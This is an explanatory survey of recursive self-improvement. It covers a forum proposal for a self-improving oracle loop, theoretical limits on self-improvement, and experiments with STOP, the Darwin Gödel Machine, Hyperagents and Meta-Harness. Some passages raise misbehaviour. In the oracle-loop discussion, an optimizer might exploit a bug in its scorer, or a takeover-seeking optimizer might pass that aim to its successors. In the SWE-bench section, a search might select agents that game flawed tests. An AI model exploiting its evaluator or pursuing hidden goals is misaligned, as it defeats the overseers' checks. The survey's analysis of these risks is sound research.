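Testing a program requires no axioms about hardware or the environment, but it takes time, and Schmidhuber uses this as an argument for proofs. If the goal is to maximize reward over a lifetime, measuring a program's actual reward would take the whole lifetime, so the machine could test only one program. In practice, a system that relies on tests has to use a limited set of sample problems and assume that later problems will be similar.

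*Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, which a forum user called jacobt had posted by May 2012, describes a simple system of this type. An oracle AI only answers questions. In this design, the questions are optimization problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding a proof or designing a part to a specification. The system has four parts:

1. A large set of sample problems, each with a short program that scores an answer between 0 and 1.
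2. An *optimizer*, which takes a problem and returns an answer. People write the first version.
3. A scorer, which runs an optimizer on all the sample problems and calculates its average score.
4. A loop, which gives the optimizer the task of writing an optimizer with a higher score.

For each sample problem, the scorer subtracts a small penalty for every step the optimizer takes. At a millionth of a point per step, a perfect answer after 200,000 steps scores 0.8. The scorer also subtracts a penalty for the compressed length of the optimizer's code. Without this penalty, the highest-scoring optimizer would store the best-known answer to every sample problem.

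The total for an optimizer is

(sum of its scores on all sample problems − 0.1 × compressed length) / number of sample problems

If the result is negative, the scorer sets it to 0. Suppose there are 10,000 sample problems and the length is in bits.

| Optimizer | Average score before the length penalty | Compressed length | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current version | 0.70 | 20,000 bits | 0.50 |
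| Candidate A | 0.74 | 30,000 bits | 0.44 |
| Candidate B | 0.73 | 21,000 bits | 0.52 |

Candidate A solves the problems better but loses because of its length. Candidate B replaces the current version, and the next round of the loop runs B to write its successor. If an optimizer fails to write a better one, the loop halves the penalty per step and doubles the time limit for the next attempt.

The weight of 0.1 penalizes length heavily when there are few sample problems. With 100 sample problems, the scores add up to at most 100, so any optimizer longer than 1,000 bits gets 0. An optimizer of a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, needs more than 100,000 sample problems to score above 0. Jacobt did not know the right weight, or whether there is a good way to balance length against performance. He suggested trying different weights on problems kept out of the sample.

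The design replaces only the optimizer, which is both the solver and the part of the wrapper that proposes changes. The sample problems, the scorer and the loop stay fixed. The optimizer writes each successor from the scorer's definition of a good optimizer, without reading its own code, though jacobt thought a practical version might build on existing answers.

Jacobt's loop also omits the break-even calculation. It accepts any increase in the score, however small, and keeps searching regardless of how many problems remain. It rejects every candidate that scores lower now, even one that would lead to much better optimizers later. A Gödel machine, by contrast, could accept a rewrite that brings no benefit for ten years if the later gain is large enough.

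One commenter objected that such a system would get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change makes things worse even though a very different program would do better. Jacobt replied that the optimizer would eventually find any better program, if necessary by trying all programs. This assumes that the optimizer contains such a search and has enough time to finish it, which could take 2^1000 attempts for a program of 1,000 bits.

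The post's main claim is that the system would be safe because it is short-sighted. A replacement has to score better immediately, so an optimizer gains nothing by giving worse answers now to have more influence later. An optimizer might still get a higher score by exploiting a bug in the scorer than by solving problems. Jacobt therefore proposed disconnecting the computer from the internet while the optimizer runs, and expected that the worst outcome would then be a bad answer.

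Another commenter asked what would happen if the first optimizer were a crude simulation of a human brain that wanted to take over the world and knew how the experiment worked. It could presumably write a successor that scored well and had the same aim. Jacobt answered that the first optimizer should have no goals in the outside world, like most machine-learning programs. But the commenter doubted that such programs could produce this sort of self-improvement at all. The safety of the design therefore depends heavily on the first optimizer, which the post leaves unspecified because it is so hard to write.

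A harmless first optimizer might still produce harmful successors. Commenters pointed to human evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction but produced people who care about many other things. The scorer measures only how well a program does on the sample problems, so programs with very different goals could get the same score. The length penalty might even favor a general ability to model the world and pursue goals, if that takes less code than a separate method for each type of problem.

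One comment also predicted that the loop would soon become irrelevant. Early on, a system that could improve itself rapidly would probably produce an optimizer that rewrites itself while it works. The scorer would test that optimizer once, but not the changes it made to itself afterward.

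## What limits does theory place on self-improvement?

Universal search tries every program, including every program that could replace it. On problems whose answers can be checked quickly, such as sliding-tile puzzles, this limits how much any replacement can improve on it.

Let *q* be a replacement that solves a puzzle *x* in *t*(*x*) steps, including the check. By Levin's bound, universal search needs fewer than 4*t*(*x*)/P(*q*) steps, where P(*q*) is the prior probability of *q*. Dividing by *t*(*x*) gives

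time of universal search / time of *q* < 4 / P(*q*)

The right side does not depend on the puzzle, so switching from universal search to *q* saves at most a constant factor.

The limit also applies to a series of replacements. Suppose universal search replaces itself with *q*₁, which replaces itself with *q*₂, and so on. After *n* replacements, the total speed-up is still less than 4/P(*q*ₙ), because *q*ₙ was in the search's list from the start. If *q*ₙ is *l* bits long, this bound is 2^(*l*+2). A system that doubles its speed with every replacement must therefore have a program of more than *n* − 2 bits after *n* replacements, so the program must grow for the doubling to continue.

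These limits are far too loose to constrain any practical gain on such problems. For a one-kilobyte program, they allow a speed-up by a factor of more than 10^2408.

The theorem only rules out a better growth rate than that of universal search, which is too slow to use. Hardly anyone starts from universal search, so a system may still improve its growth rate and not just the constant. For example, a system whose first solver takes 2^*n* steps on a puzzle with *n* tiles may well find one that takes *n*² steps.

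The bound assumes that universal search and *q* run on the same computer. But a replacement could also build a new type of hardware, and an ordinary computer might need far more than a constant factor of extra time to imitate it. Dewey (2014), in *Additively efficient universal computers*, argues that some physically possible computers could avoid this problem by building the machine they have to imitate and passing it the input. Construction would add a fixed amount of time, and the computation would then run at the new machine's speed. Dewey acknowledges that no present-day computer is flexible enough to do this. Even on such a computer, universal search would have to try all the useless programs, so the factor of 4/P(*q*) would remain.

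### Problems with no fastest program

When answers are hard to check, there may be no limit to improvement. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some functions have no fastest program, even ignoring constant factors. One version of his speed-up theorem shows that, for some functions, every program that takes *T*(*x*) steps can be replaced by one that takes at most log₂ *T*(*x*) steps on all sufficiently large inputs. If the first program takes 2^1000 steps on such an input, the other takes at most 1,000. The theorem applies to the faster program too, so the series of improvements never ends.

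Blum constructed these functions for his proof. A self-improving system would gain less from them than the theorem suggests, because each new program is faster only above some input size, which can be larger for each program in the series. On any single input, only finitely many of the improvements help, since the number of steps can't keep falling forever. Blum also proved that no general procedure can turn every program for such a function into a much faster one, so a wrapper can't rely on one to get from each program in the series to the next.

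The theorem seems to contradict Marcus Hutter's guarantee for his proof-searching algorithm, but Hutter compares the algorithm only with programs that have a proof of correctness and a proven, quickly calculated bound on their running time. Suppose his algorithm calculates one of Blum's functions in *T* steps. By Blum's theorem, some program *q* needs at most log₂ *T* steps on large inputs. If *q* had a suitable proof, with a bound close to its real running time, Hutter's theorem would imply roughly

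*T* ≤ 5 log₂ *T* + constant

This is false once *T* is large enough, so *q* must either lack a proof or have a proven bound that is far too high or too slow to calculate. A system that accepts only proven improvements would miss *q* for the same reason.

### How much information a closed system can gain

Another limit involves *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. According to *Complexity and Intelligence*, this idea is the basis of one of the Gödel-inspired challenges to self-improving minds.

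Mahoney (2008) listed arguments against recursive self-improvement in a mailing-list message, *Is there a model for RSI?* One was that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine more complex than itself.

A week later, Peter de Blanc showed that this is false. He imagined a machine that contains a model number and builds a copy of itself with the number raised by one. Its descendants are all different, so there are infinitely many of them. Only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original, so some descendant must be more complex. The parent of the first such descendant has built a machine more complex than itself.

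However, the increase is very small, and Mahoney later proved a limit on it, which Yampolskiy summarizes. In Mahoney's model, each program outputs numbers, and a fixed goal gives every number a score. Given a special input, the program outputs the code of its successor, which must do better on the same goal. Nothing enters the system from outside.

The first version and the number *n* therefore determine the *n*-th version. A short program can reconstruct it by running the first version to get the second, running the second to get the third, and so on until it reaches the *n*-th. If *K* stands for Kolmogorov complexity, then

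*K*(version *n*) ≤ *K*(version 1) + log₂ *n* + 2 log₂ log₂ *n* + *c*

The first logarithm is the space needed to write down *n*. The next term is the space needed to mark where *n* ends, and the constant *c* covers the loop. After a billion versions, the two logarithmic terms add up to only about 40 bits.

Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice. That is true of knowledge that doesn't follow from the first version, but a system can become much faster without gaining any such knowledge. For example, the 15-tile sliding puzzle has about 10 trillion solvable positions. With enough time and memory, a short program could calculate the best move for every position and store the results in a table. A solver with this table could look up each move almost instantly, even though the table contains hardly more information than the program that calculated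 it.

McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, similarly replied to de Blanc that a billion PCs probably have nearly the same complexity as one PC but can do far more. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* adds that a machine can already simulate any machine it could build, but the new machine may run much faster than the simulation.

Mahoney's definition also admits systems that hardly count as self-improving. Suppose that version *n* outputs *n* × *t* when it has *t* steps to run, and that its score is the number it outputs. Every version outscores the one before and can print its successor, so the series satisfies the definition. But no version is better than the last at making improvements. In *A model of RSI*, Mahoney called his own self-improving program "rather trivial".

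The limit on information disappears once the system receives input. McCabe cites a theorem that the complexity of a program's output is at most the complexity of the program plus that of its input, plus a constant. He notes that the input to any real device is hugely complex. Mahoney gives an example in the same message as his objection: human genes hold about 10^7 bits, but a brain can learn about 10^9 bits.

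Even a wrapper that learns only whether each candidate passed a test can gain up to one bit per test. A billion tests could supply up to a billion bits, compared with about 40 for a closed system. But not all new information is useful, since a system that copies random numbers into its code becomes more complex without learning anything.

How much the limit matters therefore depends on the problem. A closed system could in principle become a perfect solver of sliding-tile puzzles, because the rules determine every solution, but it cannot work out which messages people regard as spam.

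### Was the old system already as good?

Yampolskiy also attempts a proof that intentional recursive self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program *R* cannot solve a problem *X*. If *R* changed its own code and then solved *X*, the change would count as part of *R*'s work on the problem, so *R* could solve *X*. This contradicts the assumption, so *R* can never make such a change. Mahoney made a similar argument informally in 2008: an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent one "would already be that smart".

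The proof works if "can solve" means "will solve eventually". In that sense, universal search can already solve every problem with checkable answers that any program can solve, so no improvement would let it solve more of them. It may still take millions of years to solve a single puzzle.

The proof fails when there is a time limit. Suppose a system has one minute to solve each puzzle, but its solver takes ten minutes on the largest ones. The system spends 15,000 seconds writing and testing a new solver that takes only 6 seconds on them, so it can now solve them in time. It could not have done so before the change, even by rewriting itself first, because rewriting and solving together would have taken 15,006 seconds. In general, the contradiction arises only if *B* + *t* is at most *T*, where *B* is the number of steps the change takes, *t* is the number the new version needs, and *T* is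 the limit.

Without a time limit, the same reasoning would show that nobody can learn French, because anyone who could learn it would count as already able to speak it. People care about the difference because a student pays for the course once and can then use the language every day.

Mahoney's version also includes testing, but a tester doesn't have to be as good as what it tests. A simple program can check the moves of a puzzle solver that is far better at the puzzle than it is. It is much harder to judge a system on problems that have no such check.

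Yampolskiy also compares intelligence to energy and suggests that a system can't produce more of it, just as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. But energy obeys a conservation law, and no such law is known for the speed of algorithms. A better sorting program can do the same job in fewer steps without making any other program slower.

He argues more convincingly that hardware and the nature of some problems limit improvement. Checkers has been solved, so no program can improve on perfect play. The laws of physics limit how fast a computer of a given size and energy can run. If P does not equal NP, no amount of rewriting will produce a fast, exact method for the hardest problems in NP. Improvement must stop at these limits, but they don't show how far a given system is from reaching them.

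### What Rice's theorem and "no free lunch" rule out

According to Yampolskiy, Rice's theorem makes it impossible to test whether an arbitrary program is very intelligent. A puzzle example shows why the theorem is true and what it forbids.

No evaluator can tell, for every candidate solver, whether it solves all puzzles. For any program *h*, we can build a candidate that first runs *h*, ignores the result, and then solves the puzzle correctly. This candidate solves every puzzle if *h* stops and none if *h* runs forever. An evaluator that judged every candidate correctly could therefore tell whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no program can do this. Rice's theorem extends the result to all nontrivial properties of the function a program computes, meaning those that some computable functions have and others lack.

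An evaluator therefore can't accept every correct candidate and reject every wrong one. It will accept some wrong ones, reject some correct ones, or never finish checking some. But a wrapper can still work if it rejects some correct candidates. It can accept only programs for which it has a proof of correctness, or make only changes that preserve correctness, such as replacing a slow routine with an equivalent one. Yampolskiy acknowledges that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid the problem.

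The theorem doesn't apply to tests with a time limit either. A wrapper can always run a candidate on a hundred puzzles, stop each run after a minute, and count the solutions. But the count doesn't establish whether the candidate will solve all other puzzles.

The "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all possible ways to assign results to a finite set of candidates, all search methods that never repeat a test do equally well after the same number of tests. For example, suppose a solver has three possible settings, each either good or bad, and all eight combinations are equally likely. If a wrapper tests setting A and finds that it is good, this reveals nothing about B or C, because each is good in half of the remaining combinations. Whatever rule the wrapper uses to choose what to test next, testing two different settings finds at least one good setting with probability 3/4.

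A wrapper can't improve its search for every possible problem at once. If a new rule for choosing candidates does better on some problems, it does worse on others.

However, most of the problems in that average have no pattern. If there are a million candidates, each good or bad, fewer than one in a million of the possible assignments of good and bad have a description more than 20 bits shorter than the full list of results. Real problems usually have patterns. For example, if a puzzle solver does well with a limit of 10,000 stored positions, it will probably do about as well with 10,001.

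Universal search through possible minds is infeasible because 1/P(*q*) is so large. Yampolskiy instead attributes the infeasibility to these theorems, arguing that nothing is known that would narrow the search. But the theorems are about the number of tests, not running time, so they don't contradict Levin's guarantee, and they don't apply to rewrites that make the same tests run faster.

### Learning that outgrows its data

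A system that changes how it learns can also lose the assurance that it will do well on new examples. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (later renamed *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*), Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) examine when that assurance still holds.

Their agent can change its learning algorithm, the set of rules it can learn, its architecture, the computer it runs on, or the procedure that selects changes. It makes a change if it can prove that its utility will rise immediately. The utility depends only on what the agent can measure from data it already has, such as its error rate on past examples. A Gödel machine, by contrast, would normally have to take later harm into account.

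The result depends on how flexible the agent's rules are, as measured by their *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose a spam filter can only use rules of the form "more than *k* exclamation marks means spam". It can label a single message either way by choosing *k*. But given one message with three exclamation marks and another with seven, it can't label the first spam and the second harmless. The VC dimension of these rules is therefore 1.

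If the VC dimension is *K*, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors on its examples needs on the order of

(*K* + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples, ignoring some logarithmic factors. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples will then be within ε of the best available rule. This holds for any source of examples, provided that all of them come independently from the same source. If *K* is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every source.

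Wang and colleagues conclude that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if there is a finite limit on the VC dimension of every set of rules the agent could reach. Changing the learning algorithm can't restore the guarantee once the dimension is infinite.

The limit on VC dimension has to apply to all reachable rules taken together, not just to each set separately. Suppose each reachable set contains just one rule, so that its VC dimension is 0. If there is a set for every possible labeling, the agent can memorize its examples by switching to the set whose rule fits them. The paper's proof does assume that all reachable rules belong to one family of limited VC dimension.

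The paper also describes how an agent might lose the guarantee step by step. If its utility rewards a good fit to past examples and gives even a small bonus for more flexible rules, it can keep adding flexibility forever, with each change provably raising its utility. The result is less surprising because the bonus directly rewards the flexibility that causes the harm. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent without the bonus can also cross the boundary if nothing stops it from adding flexibility.

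Their remedy is to accept a change only if it passes two gates:

1. The new rule must belong to a family whose VC dimension is at most a limit chosen in advance for the amount of training data.
2. On separate validation examples, its error rate must be lower than the old one by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely difference between a measured error rate and the true one, and τ is an extra margin.

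The measured error of the old rule could be too high by ε, and that of the new rule too low by ε. Subtracting both from the measured improvement still leaves a true improvement of at least τ. Because each change lowers the true error by at least τ, the number of changes is limited. If the error rate starts at 0.30, the best rule in the family has an error rate of 0.05, and τ is 0.01, the agent can make at most 25 changes. It can continue only if it has enough additional data to raise the limit on flexibility.

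In the main experiment, a classifier with 150 training examples and 60 validation examples used polynomials of increasing degree, up to 30. A rule that accepted every increase unless the training error rose ended with a test error of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for the two gates. The settings list a 35% chance that a label was flipped at random. If this applied to the test labels too, even a perfect classifier would have an expected error of at least 0.35, so the two gates did about as well as possible.

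The experiment provides less evidence about the limit on flexibility. Wang and colleagues set it at 31, the number of coefficients in a one-variable polynomial of degree 30. If they measured flexibility by counting coefficients, the limit excluded nothing and only the validation gate had any effect. They also set the constant in the formula for ε to 0.10, which requires an improvement of about 0.15 plus τ. With a constant of 1, the required improvement would have been about 1.5 plus τ, and no change could have passed, since an error rate can't fall by more than 1.

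Real systems have a finite VC dimension. If a program and its stored data have at most *M* bits, there are fewer than 2^(*M*+1) possible rules, so the VC dimension is at most *M*. The guarantee therefore still holds in principle, but for one gigabyte and ε = 0.1 it could require around 800 billion examples, ignoring constant factors. The practical concern is whether flexibility grows faster than the data.

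A system without a guarantee may still learn well. Large neural networks often do well on new examples even though they are flexible enough to memorize their training data. Wang and colleagues reply that a self-modifying agent may add flexibility hundreds of times and that the risks build up. Their polynomial experiment illustrates this possibility but can't show how large neural networks would behave.

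### Fast improvement with a perfect evaluator

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) has a more optimistic result. (This is Wenyi Wang, not Charles Wang, who worked on the VC dimension result.) The model has a finite set of programs, one of which is the target. Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities. A proposed program that scores better than the current one replaces it and makes the next proposal.

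The score is the expected number of steps to the target, so lower is better. In his example with four programs, program 1 is the target.

| Current program | Proposes 1 | Proposes 2 | Proposes 3 | Proposes 4 | Expected steps to target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.67 |
| 4 | 0% | 58% | 0% | 42% | 3.06 |

Program 3 proposes the target a quarter of the time, so reaching the target directly from it would take four steps on average. But program 3 can also switch to program 2, which proposes the target much more often, and this reduces the average to 2.67 steps. Program 4 never proposes the target and can reach it only through program 2. The system benefits from programs that are good at finding better programs, as recursive self-improvement requires.

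Wang simulated sets of up to 2^20 (about a million) programs. The first program proposed all programs with equal probability, and each of the others could propose only 10 to 100 randomly chosen ones. The expected number of steps to reach the target grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. Doubling the number of programs added a roughly constant number of steps, whereas it would double the average time for blind guessing. In 100 runs with the largest set, the system always reached the target.

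The simulated system was fast because it already had the right scores. Calculating them requires knowing the target and every program's proposal probabilities, and Wang acknowledges that this takes longer than trying every program. The result therefore shows that self-improvement can take few steps if the evaluator is perfect, but not that the whole process, including evaluation, can be efficient.

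Wang suggests scoring each program by how well it performs on program-design tasks with measurable results. This score would take much less computation, but it might be noisy or biased, and programs that lead away from the target might score well. He left the effect of these errors for future work.

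## How well do language-model agents rewrite their own wrappers?

Wang's simulated system had perfect scores, whereas language-model agents have to rely on test results.

In the usual set-up, the weights of the language model (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed. The code around the model can change, including its prompts, tools, memory and search strategy. The model writes a new version of this code, and a program runs it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. The new version survives if its score is good enough. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) states the goal as a formula:

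choose *H* to maximize *J*(*M*, *H*) = average of *r*(τ, *x*)

Here *M* is the model, *H* is the harness, *x* is a task, τ is the record of what the agent did on that task, and *r* is the score for that record. The average covers many tasks and repeated runs because a model can act differently each time.

A new wrapper can help a lot even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model solves a sliding-tile puzzle in 20% of its attempts. A wrapper that requests ten independent attempts and checks the moves will solve it with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, though it may use ten times as much computation. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which changing the wrapper around a fixed model made a sixfold difference on the same benchmark.

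Universal search would take far too long to find such a wrapper. A language model narrows the search because a programmer can describe the goal in a prompt, and most of the programs the model then writes at least make sense. In effect, the model supplies a prior that favors useful programs. But Levin's guarantee no longer applies, because the model may never propose the best wrapper.

### An improver that improves itself

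Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built the first clear example of such a system. Its central part is a program called an *improver*, which takes a score function *u*, a current solution *s* and a language model *L*, and returns a new solution:

*s*′ = *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)

The first version, the *seed improver*, asks the model for several improved versions of the solution, runs the score function on each, and returns the best.

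An improver also needs a score. STOP runs it on a set of tasks and averages the scores of the solutions it returns. Zelikman and colleagues call this average the *meta-utility*, û. Because an improver is itself a piece of code with a score, STOP can then apply it to itself:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(û, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

The current improver receives its own source code as the solution to improve and the meta-utility as the score function. The code it returns becomes the next improver.

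The main test used learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits, with a label for whether a hidden selection of those bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the solver has to predict the right labels for new strings. With GPT-4, the average meta-utility over five runs on new instances of the task rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement, though individual runs sometimes got worse from one round to the next.

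While rewriting the improver, GPT-4 saw only placeholders where the task would go, so it could not tailor the improver to parity problems. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers, produced after four rounds, on five other tasks.

| Task | Initial solution | After the seed improver | After the rewritten improver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
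| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfiability | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network to cut as many links as possible | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The rewritten improver did better every time, though by only 1.5 points on the assignment task. A typical improver might gain less, since this one was chosen for its good results.

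GPT-4 proposed several well-known search methods, most often beam search, in which the improver keeps the best few attempts and extends each of them. It also proposed simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local maximum, and genetic algorithms. Many of the genetic algorithms could not have worked, because they changed random characters in the code.

Weaker models made their improvers worse. With GPT-3.5, the average meta-utility fell, and only 3 of 25 runs ended with an improvement of at least 3%. GPT-3.5 had started ahead, at 65% compared with 61% for GPT-4, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more elaborate solutions that ran out of time. One of GPT-3.5's ideas was to replace text at random in a few lines of code. Short solutions often still worked after this, but the longer improver did not. Other GPT-3.5 improvers returned the code they received unchanged, which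 ended all progress. With Mixtral, an open model, the improvers got worse more slowly because most of the changes were small and harmless. The loop therefore seems to need a model that can already improve the code it receives.

STOP can rewrite its improver, the code that proposes changes, but the model, the meta-utility and the loop that calls the improver stay fixed. Zelikman and colleagues did not regard this as full recursive self-improvement, because the model never changes, and did not think STOP's scaffolds were better than those written by experts. STOP also keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite can spoil all later ones.

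### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) avoids this weakness by keeping an archive of earlier versions. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with tests on programming tasks. Each version is a coding agent, a repository of Python code around a fixed language model. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files.

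Each iteration produces one new agent:

1. The DGM picks a parent from the archive.
2. The parent's logs from earlier tests go to a language model, which proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
4. The resulting child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the DGM discards it.

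A child can join the archive without beating its parent. Every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent, and that chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. A simplified version of this rule divides each agent's score by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets 0.10, while one that solves 30% and has one child gets 0.15, so the weaker agent is more likely to be the next parent.

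Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix a described problem in an existing Python project, often by editing several files. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks involve writing one file from scratch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the changes. The agents also used it when tested on SWE-bench, but used OpenAI's o3-mini when tested on Polyglot.

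| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The gain on Polyglot was 24 points on the tasks used in the search but 16.5 points on the full benchmark. Selecting the highest of many scores on a small sample normally leads to such a drop, as in parameter tuning.

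The best agents had more precise tools, which could show selected lines of a file and replace a single piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account, and had a model choose the best result. Part of the gain comes from the additional computation these extra attempts use per task.

On SWE-bench, the best agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but closed commercial agents did better. On Polyglot, it scored far higher than Aider, a coding agent that its developer had tested on that benchmark for over a year. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred what Zhang and colleagues call "significant API costs". Iterations ran two at a time, so each pair of new agents took roughly eight hours.

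### Do the changes work elsewhere?

A wrapper that only suited Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be of little use once a newer model came out. Zhang and colleagues therefore put other models into the first and best agents without further search. They also tested the best agent from each benchmark on the other one.

| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
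| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

With the first agent's code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the tasks, slightly fewer than its predecessor. It solved 59.5% with the evolved code, so the first wrapper had evidently limited its performance.

That also helps explain the size of the DGM's gains. Zhang and colleagues made the first agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. The experiment shows that a model can turn a bare wrapper into a good one, but improving an already good wrapper may be much harder.

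Improvements transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved there, but the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. One possible reason is that fixing a large project requires skills that writing a single file does not.

### What the archive and self-modification contribute

Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM with one part removed at a time. In the first version, the initial agent wrote every change, and its own code never improved. The agents it edited got better at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The second version had no archive and always edited the latest agent that could still edit code, so after a bad change, every later agent had to start from the damaged code. The full DGM beat both versions on both benchmarks.

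The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent illustrates why the archive helps. Two of its ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. Jacobt's loop, which accepts only immediate improvements, would have rejected both.

The full DGM did better over the whole run than the version in which only the first agent makes changes, which shows that self-modification helped. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from later agents being better at making changes, because the two runs soon had different agents to work on. The DGM also relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score will be better at editing itself. This is plausible because self-editing is a coding task, but the benchmarks do not measure it directly.

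### The trouble with SWE-bench

The DGM used SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench without the tasks that human reviewers considered unsolvable. OpenAI stopped using this version in February 2026 after an audit found flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

Flawed tests make the score of 50% hard to interpret as a measure of coding ability. It may be too low, because the tests could have rejected some correct solutions. The increase from 20% is more reliable, since both agents faced the same kind of tests. But the DGM selects for passing the tests, so it could also have favored agents that happened to produce what a flawed test expected.

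Zhang and colleagues also worried that language models have probably seen SWE-bench in training, because it is so widely used. Part of the gain from a better wrapper might then come from helping the model use what it remembers. They considered this less likely for Polyglot. The gain of 16.5 points on the full Polyglot benchmark, though smaller than the gain on SWE-bench, is better evidence that the DGM improved its agents.

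### Editing the code that proposes changes

The DGM can rewrite the agent that carries out a change but not the step that decides what to change. Its designers wrote this step by hand for coding, and it stays fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed this restriction. (Jenny Zhang was a lead author of both papers.)

They argued that the DGM's approach would not work well outside coding. An agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. A *hyperagent* therefore combines two agents in one program. The *task agent* works on the problems, and the *meta agent* rewrites the program, including its own code. The archive works as in the DGM.

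The main experiment trained hyperagents both to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper and to write reward functions, which define success for a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. During the search, the reward functions had to make the robot walk forward, but in the final test they had to make it raise its body as high as possible.

The table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 iterations each.

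| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0 | 0 |
| DGM with its fixed step rewritten by hand for these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents did better than a DGM that people had customized for the job, but the difference was not statistically significant in either column, so the main benefit is that nobody had to customize them. On the robot task, hyperagents nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, whereas the customized DGM often found only rewards that made it stand tall.

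The rise from 0 to 0.710 on paper decisions exaggerates how much the system learned about judging papers. The first agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would be correct about half the time. A better comparison is the 0.630 scored by a reviewing agent that people had written for an earlier project.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the hyperagents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. This 18-point gain is similar to the DGM's, even though hyperagents were not designed specifically for coding. The meta agents also developed useful practices, such as storing notes between iterations and tracking past scores.

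The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other systems related to the DGM. Live-SWE-agent changes its tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's whole lineage performs.

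### Searching for a better harness

Meta-Harness separates the agent that makes the changes from the system being changed. The agent, called the *proposer*, is Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It writes new harnesses for another model or another copy of the same model. The proposer's own code never changes, so a better harness does not improve the next search.

Its main innovation is how much information the proposer gets. A folder holds the code, the scores and a full record of the tests for every harness tried so far. The proposer searches these files for the causes of failures. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per iteration. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses and takes a few hours.

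Lee and colleagues tested how much the records matter on a text classification task. When the proposer had only code and scores, the median harness got 34.6% of the answers right. Adding summaries written by a language model raised this to only 34.9%. Access to the full records, which unlike scores may show why a harness is bad, raised it to 50.0%.

The best harness the search found for this task scored 48.6% on test data, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, and gave the model less than a quarter as much text. On nine other data sets not used in the search, its lead was smaller, at 73.1% to 70.2%.

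In a second experiment, Meta-Harness designed a way to look up solved examples for olympiad-level mathematics problems. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which had not been used in Meta-Harness's search. Most of that gain came from looking up examples at all, since the new method beat a standard keyword search by only 1.3 points.

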